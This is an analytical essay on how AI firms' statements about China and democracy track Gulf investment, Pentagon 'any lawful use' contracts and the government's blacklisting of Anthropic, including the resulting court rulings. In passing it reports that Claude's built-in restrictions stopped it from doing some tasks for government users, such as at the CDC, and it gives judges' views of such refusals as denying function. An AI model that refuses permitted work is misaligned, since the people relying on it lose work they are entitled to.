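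Musk is consistent in a different way, since he has spoken warmly of both China and Saudi Arabia. His car company, Tesla, has a large factory in Shanghai, and Humain is one of his investors. Google's position is closer to OpenAI's. It wrote in February 2025 that "democracies should lead in AI development", four months after agreeing to build an AI hub in Saudi Arabia with the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

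### Amodei's leaked memo

Anthropic was once more selective than its rivals about Gulf money. In 2024 the administrators of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares. CNBC reported that Anthropic would not accept Saudi Arabia as a buyer, on national security grounds, but did not plan to object to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. Mubadala bought about $500 million of the shares. That October, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei wrote that democracies had to set the terms for powerful AI, both to avoid being overpowered and "to prevent human rights abuses within authoritarian countries".

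In July 2025 Amodei told Anthropic's staff, in a Slack message that WIRED obtained, that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he admitted that the money would "enrich dictators" and wrote, "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it." But he considered "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult principle for a business to follow.

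His main reason was competition. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without some of it. He would have preferred all AI companies to stay out of the region, but since they had not, he saw no contradiction in supporting a ban while reluctantly doing what it would have prohibited.

He also distinguished between taking money and giving up control. He still opposed large training centres in the Gulf for the same reason he opposed selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China: both would hand part of the AI supply chain to authoritarian governments. He conceded that investors would gain "some soft power", because Anthropic would want their money again in later rounds, but he wrote that the company should refuse if they asked for more than a financial stake. He expected accusations of hypocrisy, which The Intercept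 quotes him dismissing as a "Comms Headache" caused by critics who did not understand the substance.

Amodei's argument about competition is reasonable. People can campaign for higher taxes without volunteering to pay extra, and a company that refuses money its rivals accept may only weaken itself. His argument justifies taking the investment, but not saying so little about it in public.

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, co-led the $30 billion round of February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) had reported that MGX was discussing a contribution of hundreds of millions of dollars, which would be at most about 3% of that round. MGX invested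 again in May, when Anthropic raised $65 billion. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser who oversees G42. MGX also holds stakes in OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), so Amodei was right that his rivals would take Gulf money.

Anthropic published its policy paper on China in the same month as MGX's second investment. In the paper, Anthropic accuses the Chinese Communist Party of using AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, and says that democracies must lead. The Intercept points out that the paper does not mention Abu Dhabi's stake, although the State Department has described credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and censorship in the UAE. Matthew Tokson, a law professor who broadly supports chip controls on China, told The Intercept that the investment makes Anthropic's arguments look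 more like "a cynical policy position than a sincere passion for democracy".

The memo is evidence against that reading. Amodei told his own staff that the money would enrich dictators and promised limits on what investors could ask for, which an executive who cared nothing about authoritarianism would have had little reason to do. He also made part of the argument publicly in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, a month before MGX's first investment. He wrote that undemocratic countries with large data centres posed some danger, because their governments could seize the computers, but that China worried him more because it develops powerful AI itself. The gap between his private and public statements is therefore real, but it is narrower than The Intercept suggests and concerns the money more than the danger.

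Anthropic's models also run in the Gulf, regardless of Amodei's views on data centres there. Microsoft lists them among the models it runs on its chips in the UAE, and The Intercept found internet records suggesting that G42 and MGX had set up access to Claude for their staff.

### Is there a good reason to treat them differently?

The best defence of treating China differently is that a country's danger to the United States depends on what it can do and what it wants, not only on how it is governed. China trains some of the world's best models and has a military that could fight America's. The UAE and Saudi Arabia buy most of their advanced AI from American companies and cooperate with American forces. So it makes sense to worry more about China even if all three governments treat dissidents badly.

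American deals can also push Chinese suppliers out. G42 used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies, but under American pressure it sold the shares and agreed to remove the equipment before Microsoft invested. The UAE has since joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to keep China out of AI supply chains. By July 2026, 22 other countries and the European Union had also signed, according to Seth (2026), in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*. If Washington had refused to sell, Huawei might have filled the gap, although it has struggled to make enough advanced chips for China.

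Security conditions are another part of the defence. Microsoft and G42 signed a binding agreement covering cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, customer checks and responsible AI. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE to help stop American technology from being diverted.

All of this supports the deals on strategic grounds, but it doesn't fit the moral language OpenAI and Anthropic used. Most of the conditions are meant to stop chips or models from reaching China. A chip that never leaves Abu Dhabi can still help the government watch its own people, which is the kind of abuse Amodei said democracies should prevent. BIS's July 2026 rule also made it easier for the UAE government to get some goods restricted for "crime control" reasons, a category that exists partly to protect human rights.

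The companies could avoid the problem by saying that America and its partners should stay ahead of China, and they sometimes come close. Altman described Stargate UAE as part of an effort to work with "allies and partners", according to Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*. Anthropic's May 2026 paper contrasts "the US and its allies" with authoritarian governments, but the UAE is a close American partner and an authoritarian state. Talking about democracy sounds better, and probably persuades more people in Congress, than talking about partners whose governments jail critics.

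### Official policy or type of government?

US policy predicts what these companies say about a country much better than its type of government does. Saudi Arabia and China have the same freedom score, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic direct almost all their public criticism at China. The main exceptions are Anthropic's refusal of Saudi money in 2024 and Amodei's warnings about data centres in undemocratic countries. In a memo, Amodei also opposed training centres in the Gulf, against a policy that Trump had personally promoted two months earlier.

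What companies say about a country seems to depend on whether Washington regards it as a partner or a rival, rather than on how strict US export rules are in a given month. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would deny licences for certain chips bound for China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026), but Anthropic still attacked China that May. Microsoft was friendly towards the UAE both when Biden was granting few licences and when Trump was granting more.

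Commercial interest would also lead most of these companies to speak more gently about the Gulf monarchies than about China, because the Gulf offers them money and sites while China keeps OpenAI and Anthropic out. Nvidia and Musk have both had business to protect in China, and both have spoken more gently about it than OpenAI or Anthropic, even though Washington regards it as a rival. That suggests that a company's sales matter more than official policy when the two conflict. But Nvidia also needed US licences to sell to China, so its gentler tone helped its dealings with the US government too, and Musk is one man with unusually wide business interests.

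## What do defence contracts change in company rules and statements?

Most AI companies publish rules on how customers may use their models, and several of those rules once barred military use. Rules are dated and exactly worded, so they are easier to compare with a contract than an executive's tone is. If defence work influences companies, they should loosen these rules around the time they seek or win it, and give reasons the Pentagon would welcome.

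### Google makes a pledge and drops it

In 2018 Google was using AI to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April, and dozens resigned in May, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). At the start of June, Google reportedly told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, according to Sophos. It published a set of AI principles the following week.

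In its 2018 AI principles, Google promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. It also said it would "actively look for more ways" to help the armed forces with work such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. It did not mention China or democracy. That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

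Google still had its pledge not to build AI for weapons when it won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract in 2022. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, the blog post announcing its new principles, Google cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead. It didn't name China or tell readers that it had removed the ban on weapons.

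The change came five months before Google's $200 million Pentagon award, so the award cannot have caused it, although the hope of winning one could have. Two other explanations fit the timing about as well. DeepSeek had released R1 two weeks before the change, and Google's main rivals had all opened their models to military or intelligence work during 2024.

### The rule changes of 2024

OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until January 10, 2024, when the company removed the second term. The Intercept first reported the change in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). OpenAI's spokesman said the company wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply", according to The Decoder.

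Army Technology quotes a more informative explanation. OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and it said it was unclear whether the old policy allowed this. Neither explanation involved a foreign threat. OpenAI therefore started its defence work before it changed the rule. It could have resolved the uncertainty with an exception for defensive cybersecurity, but it removed the whole ban.

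In October 2024, Lazzaro (2024), in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, described OpenAI's efforts to win national-security customers. A week later, on the day Biden issued a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) published its own approach to the subject. OpenAI wrote that AI could "strengthen democratic values" or "undermine them", as quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach*, and called for continued US leadership. OpenAI thus adopted the language of democracy while it was looking for customers, after it had changed its rule but before it won a large contract.

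Anthropic loosened its rules in June 2024 by writing exceptions into its contracts so that selected government agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, for example to detect covert influence campaigns or get early warning of military action. It kept its bans on designing weapons, spreading disinformation and malicious hacking. In October, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for an alliance of democracies, and in November Palantir began offering Claude to defence agencies.

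Meta's rules for Llama banned military and espionage uses until November 2024, when it made an exception for US agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that China and other competitors were racing to build their own open models. He argued that America and the wider democratic world would benefit if American models beat them. Meta was the only one of the four companies to name China when it announced its change, although it had the least to gain from the Pentagon because anyone can download Llama for free. Its worry about restrictions on open models is a better explanation for naming China than any contract.

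Fortune (2024) reported that in November 2024 most of the military's work with generative AI appeared to consist of small projects and tests, but said the relationship could become huge. None of these companies, then, was giving up its principles for much money at the time. If money was the motive, they mostly hoped to earn it later.

### What the July 2025 contracts contained

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In the announcement, the office's head, Doug Matty, said AI would help to "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries" but did not name any.

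The contracts stayed secret for more than a year. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Under the contracts, the Pentagon could also brief the companies on its missions and the threats it faced, and they would comment on its AI strategy and forecast the risks of future models. Google also agreed to brief officials on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries".

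Briefings like these could change what a company says without any pressure, but the companies could also influence the Pentagon, since they help to shape its view of the threat. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts tend to stress "self-beneficial skewed risks such as a purported AI arms race". The released pages show what the companies agreed to provide but not what anyone said in the briefings, so we cannot tell from them which side influenced the other more.

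xAI promoted its award without relying on the race narrative. Katie Miller, who had joined the company from the Trump administration, called Grok the "only truth-seeking AI available to the US Government", Fortune (2025) reported. Nine days later Trump ordered agencies to buy only models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and the Pentagon issued guidance on applying that policy in October 2026, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Elon Musk had used the phrase for years, so xAI was not copying the order. It did, however, choose a sales pitch that suited the administration's quarrel with "woke" AI.

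### "Any lawful use"

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). He told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A company could still publish its own rules for other customers but could no longer use them to stop the Pentagon from doing something legal.

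Hegseth repeatedly described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But he did not name China in the memo, and he asked companies to change their terms, not their public statements.

xAI accepted first, agreeing in February to let the military use Grok in classified systems for all lawful purposes. It did not respond to requests for comment, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). It was also the only frontier AI company bidding in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, apart from OpenAI's limited part in a bid, as Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports. OpenAI offered to turn voice commands into digital instructions but not to control drones or select targets.

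OpenAI reached its own classified deal on February 27, hours after the administration moved to cut off Anthropic for refusing similar terms. Sam Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed". On February 28 the company published part of the wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines". It said the Pentagon could not use its technology to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes decisions automatically.

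OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is weaker than the company's red line on weapons. It lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, but OpenAI says the contract fixes the laws and policies as they stood when it signed. In the published text, however, the clause on human control gives no date for the laws or policies it refers to. The only Pentagon policy with a date is a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which OpenAI cites for its testing requirements.

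In June, Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to give the Pentagon 90 days to update the same directive. He also told national-security agencies to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly acted against the administration's AI policy.

OpenAI also relies on practical safeguards. It runs the models in its own cloud, which it says rules out fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model on the device. It keeps control of its safety filters and has staff with security clearances working alongside the military. These safeguards may protect its red lines better than the contract does, but outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of how they work.

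Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he was "not confident in the language at all". Anthropic partly funds the political group he co-founded, so he isn't a neutral judge. The Intercept is itself suing OpenAI over copyright.

The same lawsuit for Pentagon records produced a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says this was a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. The government has blacked out the equivalent passage in the February 27 version, so outsiders can't check whether the phrase is there. Even if OpenAI is right, the draft shows that the Pentagon wanted models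 that would seldom refuse, in addition to a promise not to enforce usage rules.

In April, Google signed a contract allowing the Pentagon to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI had kept control of its own. The contract reportedly says that the Pentagon should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google has no veto, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, dismissed the limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

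In May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among them. Meta and Anthropic were not among the eight.

The companies that accepted these terms gave patriotic reasons but again avoided naming China. OpenAI wrote of "growing threats from potential adversaries" and said it believed "strongly in democracy". Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

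### Which came first?

| Company | Defence work before the rule change | Rule change | Named China or democracies at the time? | Later defence work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity work with DARPA | Removed military ban, January 2024 | Neither | Award, July 2025; classified deal, February 2026 |
| Anthropic | None known | Exceptions for selected agencies, June 2024 | Neither | Sales through Palantir, November 2024; award, July 2025 |
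| Meta | None known | Opened Llama to US agencies, November 2024 | Both | No award in July 2025 |
| Google | Share of cloud contract, 2022 | Dropped weapons pledge, February 2025 | Democracies | Award, July 2025; classified deal, April 2026 |
| xAI | None known | No known ban to remove | Not applicable | Award, July 2025; classified deal, February 2026 |

All four companies that changed their rules did so before their largest defence deals. OpenAI and Google already had some military business, so they were partly bringing their rules into line with what they were doing, and probably also preparing to bid for more. By contrast, the government openly demanded the "any lawful use" terms, and companies then accepted them. This is very clear evidence that the government influenced companies, but the influence was on what they allow the military to do.

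The evidence that defence work changed what companies say about China is much weaker. xAI accepted the broadest terms and said the least about China, while Meta named China and won no Pentagon award. OpenAI did shift from talking about clear rules to democracy and then adversaries as its defence business grew. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced a new set of principles on July 8. OpenAI called these an "evolution in our approach" and attributed them to changes in AI's capabilities, in safeguards and in "the global threat environment", but did not list its own contracts as a cause. July 8 was also the last day of Hegseth's 180-day deadline, but OpenAI had accepted his terms months earlier, so the date may be a coincidence.

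OpenAI and Google probably wrote about "democracies" rather than "China" in these documents because of their audience. OpenAI discussed China openly when it wrote to the White House in March 2025, but an announcement about military work also has to persuade engineers and ordinary customers, some of whom dislike the idea of an arms race with China.

### Pressure from staff and customers

Google's employees had much more success in 2018 than in 2026. In 2026, more than 560 of them published a letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work, and news of the company's deal with the Pentagon broke hours later, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The signatories made up well under 1% of the workforce. Google had fired dozens of employees in 2024 after protests over a contract with the Israeli government, which may have discouraged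 others from signing. Refusing would also have been riskier by 2026, since OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to such work and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had shown how it might respond.

Objections inside the company still had some effect. Tom's Hardware reports that, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Two months later, it signed the classified deal. Google now seems willing to take the Pentagon as a customer while still refusing particular weapons projects.

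OpenAI faced more pressure from its users. After its deal, many of them supported Anthropic and made Claude the most popular app in Apple's store, ahead of ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, that pressure led OpenAI to publish details of the contract. On March 2 the company announced new wording that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers, and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Users and staff therefore visibly influenced what OpenAI and Google said about the limits of their military work, and the Pentagon had no obvious reason to want those limits advertised.

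### Palantir and Scale AI

Palantir earned about $1.2 billion from the US government in 2024, roughly 42% of its revenue. It took up work on the Pentagon's Project Maven after Google left, and by May 2025 the ceiling on its main Maven contract had risen from $480 million to almost $1.3 billion. Scale AI won a Pentagon agreement worth up to about $250 million in 2022. Over the same years, Palantir's Alex Karp and Scale's Alexandr Wang became two of the people in the industry best known for warning about China.

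Either salesmanship or sincere belief could explain this. Congress will spend more on military AI if it is more afraid of China, and both men asked for that spending. But people who already fear China are also drawn to defence work. Those who succeed are then invited to testify and write for newspapers, so the public hears more warnings even if the executives' opinions never change.

There is some evidence that both men believe what they say about China. Wang has said that a visit there in 2018 alarmed him. Scale had little defence business at the time, but he was already selling to the Pentagon when he told the story publicly. Palantir told investors in 2020 that it would not work with the Chinese Communist Party and that this might limit its growth. But it gave up little by refusing, because it depended on American defence and intelligence contracts that selling to Beijing would have put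 at risk.

Karp also argued in 2019 that elected officials, not technology executives, should decide how the government uses technology. Hegseth imposed much the same principle on the industry seven years later. Karp may well have believed in the principle, but it was also convenient for Palantir, because Google had just given up a contract by taking the opposite view.

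## Did government punishment change what Anthropic said?

OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted the "any lawful use" term. Anthropic refused it in February 2026, and the government tried to cut the company off from all federal business. In June the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models. If officials can frighten an AI company into changing what it says about foreign states, the change is most likely to appear at Anthropic.

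### The refusal

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon was planning to offer Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up all but two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company still would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

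Dario Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. He wrote that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight on its own. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the designation would mean that Anthropic endangers national security,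 while using the Act would mean that national security depends on it.

On February 26, Amodei wrote publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and said no military contractor could do any business with it. A government lawyer later told Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, that Hegseth's statement about contractors had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When Lin asked why Hegseth had made it, the lawyer said he didn't know. Lin described the exchange in her March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

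Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on March 3, under two different laws. Michael had given the reasons in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic had insisted on limits stricter than the law, could alter its models, and had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), that operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael also objected to what the company had said publicly, complaining that it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

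Anthropic answered that it cannot see, change or switch off Claude once it is running on a classified network, so its two restrictions were only written terms. It suggested that the dispute over the raid came from a misunderstanding.

The punishment was severe enough to test whether such pressure would change what Anthropic said. Anthropic told Lin that it had expected several hundred million dollars of public-sector revenue in 2026 and might now lose that business. It also said that more than 100 worried business customers had contacted it and that deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled. These figures come from Anthropic, which submitted them to win its case, but the government did not dispute that its actions were serious enough to discourage an ordinary speaker.

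### When can the government punish a contractor for speech?

The Supreme Court set the main rule in two cases it decided on the same day in 1996. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, a Kansas rubbish haulier lost his county contract after publicly criticising the county's board. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing work because of their speech, much as it protects public employees. Judges must still weigh that right against the government's interests as a customer, and the government can win by proving it would have ended the contract anyway.

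In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, the city stopped using a towing company's trucks after its owner refused to donate to the mayor's re-election campaign. The Court held that the city could not punish a contractor for refusing political support. Both cases concerned companies that already worked for the government, as Anthropic did, and the Court left open how far the rule in *Umbehr* protects new bidders. In the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), several free-speech groups asked Lin to rule for Anthropic.

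*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) deals with government pressure applied through other companies. The association accused a New York financial regulator of pushing insurers to drop it because it supported gun rights. The Supreme Court unanimously let the lawsuit go ahead, because officials may not coerce private companies to suppress someone's speech. Hegseth's instruction to contractors was similar, since he was telling Anthropic's customers to stop doing business with the company.

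To win a retaliation case, a company must show that the Constitution protects what it said, that the government's response would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from saying more, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can then try to prove it would have done the same anyway. A company doesn't have to show that it fell silent, so Anthropic could win without changing its public statements. The rulings are therefore better evidence of why officials acted than of whether their pressure changed what the company said.

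Anthropic's case is difficult because the company both refused a contract term and criticised the Pentagon for demanding it. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that punishing the refusal isn't in itself punishing speech. But it treats Trump's label "WOKE COMPANY" and Hegseth's complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric" as close to admissions that the company's views were part of what angered them.

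### Two courts reach different answers

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
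| Result | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one on September 25, 2026 |

Lin blocked the first designation on March 26, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's instruction to contractors. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude and find another supplier, but that it appeared to be punishing Anthropic for criticising its position in the press. She called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Her ruling was preliminary and concerned who was likely to win. The government appealed a week later, as Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in Washington.

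Lin's final ruling, on August 27, was stronger. By then the government had produced its full record, which she called "slim", and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI models. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's criticism. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic right after punishing it, saying "we are very close here", and that the government was still discussing work on Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive settings. She thought officials who really feared sabotage would have done neither. She held that the balancing test from the contractor cases did not apply, but that Anthropic would have won under it too.

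In April the D.C. Circuit, which was reviewing the second designation, refused to suspend it while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of a court managing military procurement during a war.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. They relied on the broader wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. They held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, even if Anthropic's intentions were good. Anthropic said that it could not switch Claude off remotely, but Bot Mutiny quotes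 the judges' reply that the Pentagon could not use systems that "remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic would also train.

Katsas and Rao agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But they found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Lin had focused on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the talks. The courts disagreed about why officials acted, but they also emphasised different speech.

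Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" during the argument in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She noted that the law lists manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious changes to a product, and concluded that it covers only deliberate and deceptive subversion. Anthropic had been open about its limits. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

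The timing partly supports the majority. On February 24, two days before Amodei publicly refused the terms, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation unless Anthropic accepted them. If Anthropic had signed, it would probably have escaped punishment despite what Amodei had already written about AI and surveillance. But the dispute had been in the press for weeks by then, and Michael cited Anthropic's public criticism as a reason to distrust the company. The refusal seems to have triggered the punishment, and the criticism probably made it harsher.

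Katsas and Rao also wrote that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Government lawyers often cited an episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem. The episode supports a worry about using the wrong version, but it is little evidence about whether Anthropic would disrupt a military operation.

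On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force in the meantime.

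### The June export controls

It is less clear that Commerce Department officials meant their letter of June 2026 as punishment. The Pentagon was worried that Claude might refuse an order from the US military, while Commerce was worried about who else could use Anthropic's models, including foreign military intelligence services. Officials who wanted to keep a powerful model from foreign governments might have sent the same letter to a company they liked.

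There are still reasons for suspicion. Foretek (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the Pentagon had reaffirmed its own designation on June 3. Commerce sent its letter the same month, skipping the usual reviews. It restricted even citizens of allied countries, which was far broader than a concern about Chinese or Russian intelligence required. However, the government was also discussing using Mythos itself, so it had reason to keep the model available, and Commerce later lifted the controls.

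Anthropic complied. Objecting to the principle would have been awkward, because it had argued for more than a year that the government should use export controls to keep powerful AI from rivals. It could fairly say that controls on chips for China are different from a ban on foreign users everywhere. But the episode gave Anthropic a new commercial reason to be wary of export controls in general, so it was a test of whether the company's support for them would weaken.

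### Anthropic's statements before and after

| Date | What had just happened | On China and chips | On the administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The White House asked for ideas on AI policy | Asked for controls on Nvidia's H20 chip | Credited Trump's first term with starting chip controls |
| October 2025 | White House adviser David Sacks accused it of fear-mongering to win regulation | Stressed its own ban on Chinese-controlled customers | Praised Trump's AI Action Plan |
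| January 2026 | Trump approved H200 sales to China; contract talks were under way | Compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea | Called for firm limits on abuses of AI within democracies |
| February 26–27, 2026 | Hegseth's ultimatum, then the ban | Cited its ban on companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party and its support for chip controls | Said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position |
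| March 5, 2026 | The formal designation | Not the subject | Apologised for the tone of a leaked message and offered continued help to the military |
| April 2026 | The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation | Not the subject | Promised to work "productively with the government" |
| May 2026 | Trump's summit in China | Called for stricter export controls and better protection against technology theft | Disagreed with its policy on chips |
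| September 2026 | The D.C. Circuit ruled against it | Not the subject | "Respectfully" disagreed |
| December 2026 | Commerce had lifted the June controls | Opposed selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them | Continued to oppose Trump's policy on chips |

Anthropic's tone towards officials changed most in the first week of March. In a leaked message, Amodei had told staff that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not given Trump "dictator-style praise". He apologised the day after The Information reported the message, and said it did not reflect his considered views. He also offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the military switched to other products.

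Amodei's opinion of the administration had probably not changed much in a few days, so the leaked message looks more candid than the apology. But he had good reasons to apologise that did not involve fear of further punishment. He still hoped for a deal, and a court was about to judge whether the government or his company had behaved unreasonably.

He had also been polite to officials before they punished him. In a January email to Michael, he said he was making his proposals "with tremendous respect and deference" for the Pentagon's expertise. So his later polite public statements were partly a return to the tone he had used in private.

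Anthropic's later statements were conciliatory. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that after the April ruling, Anthropic said it had needed to sue to protect itself and its customers but was focused on working with the government. When it lost in September, it said it respectfully disagreed, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By then it was preparing to sell shares and warning investors about the dispute, which gave it another reason to sound calm.

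Anthropic's lawyers were much blunter, accusing the government in court of illegal retaliation. Companies usually speak more forcefully in legal briefs than in press statements, and Anthropic could not have won without making the accusation. But it also sought a rehearing the month before its shares began trading. A thoroughly frightened company would probably have settled or dropped the case, particularly so close to a share sale.

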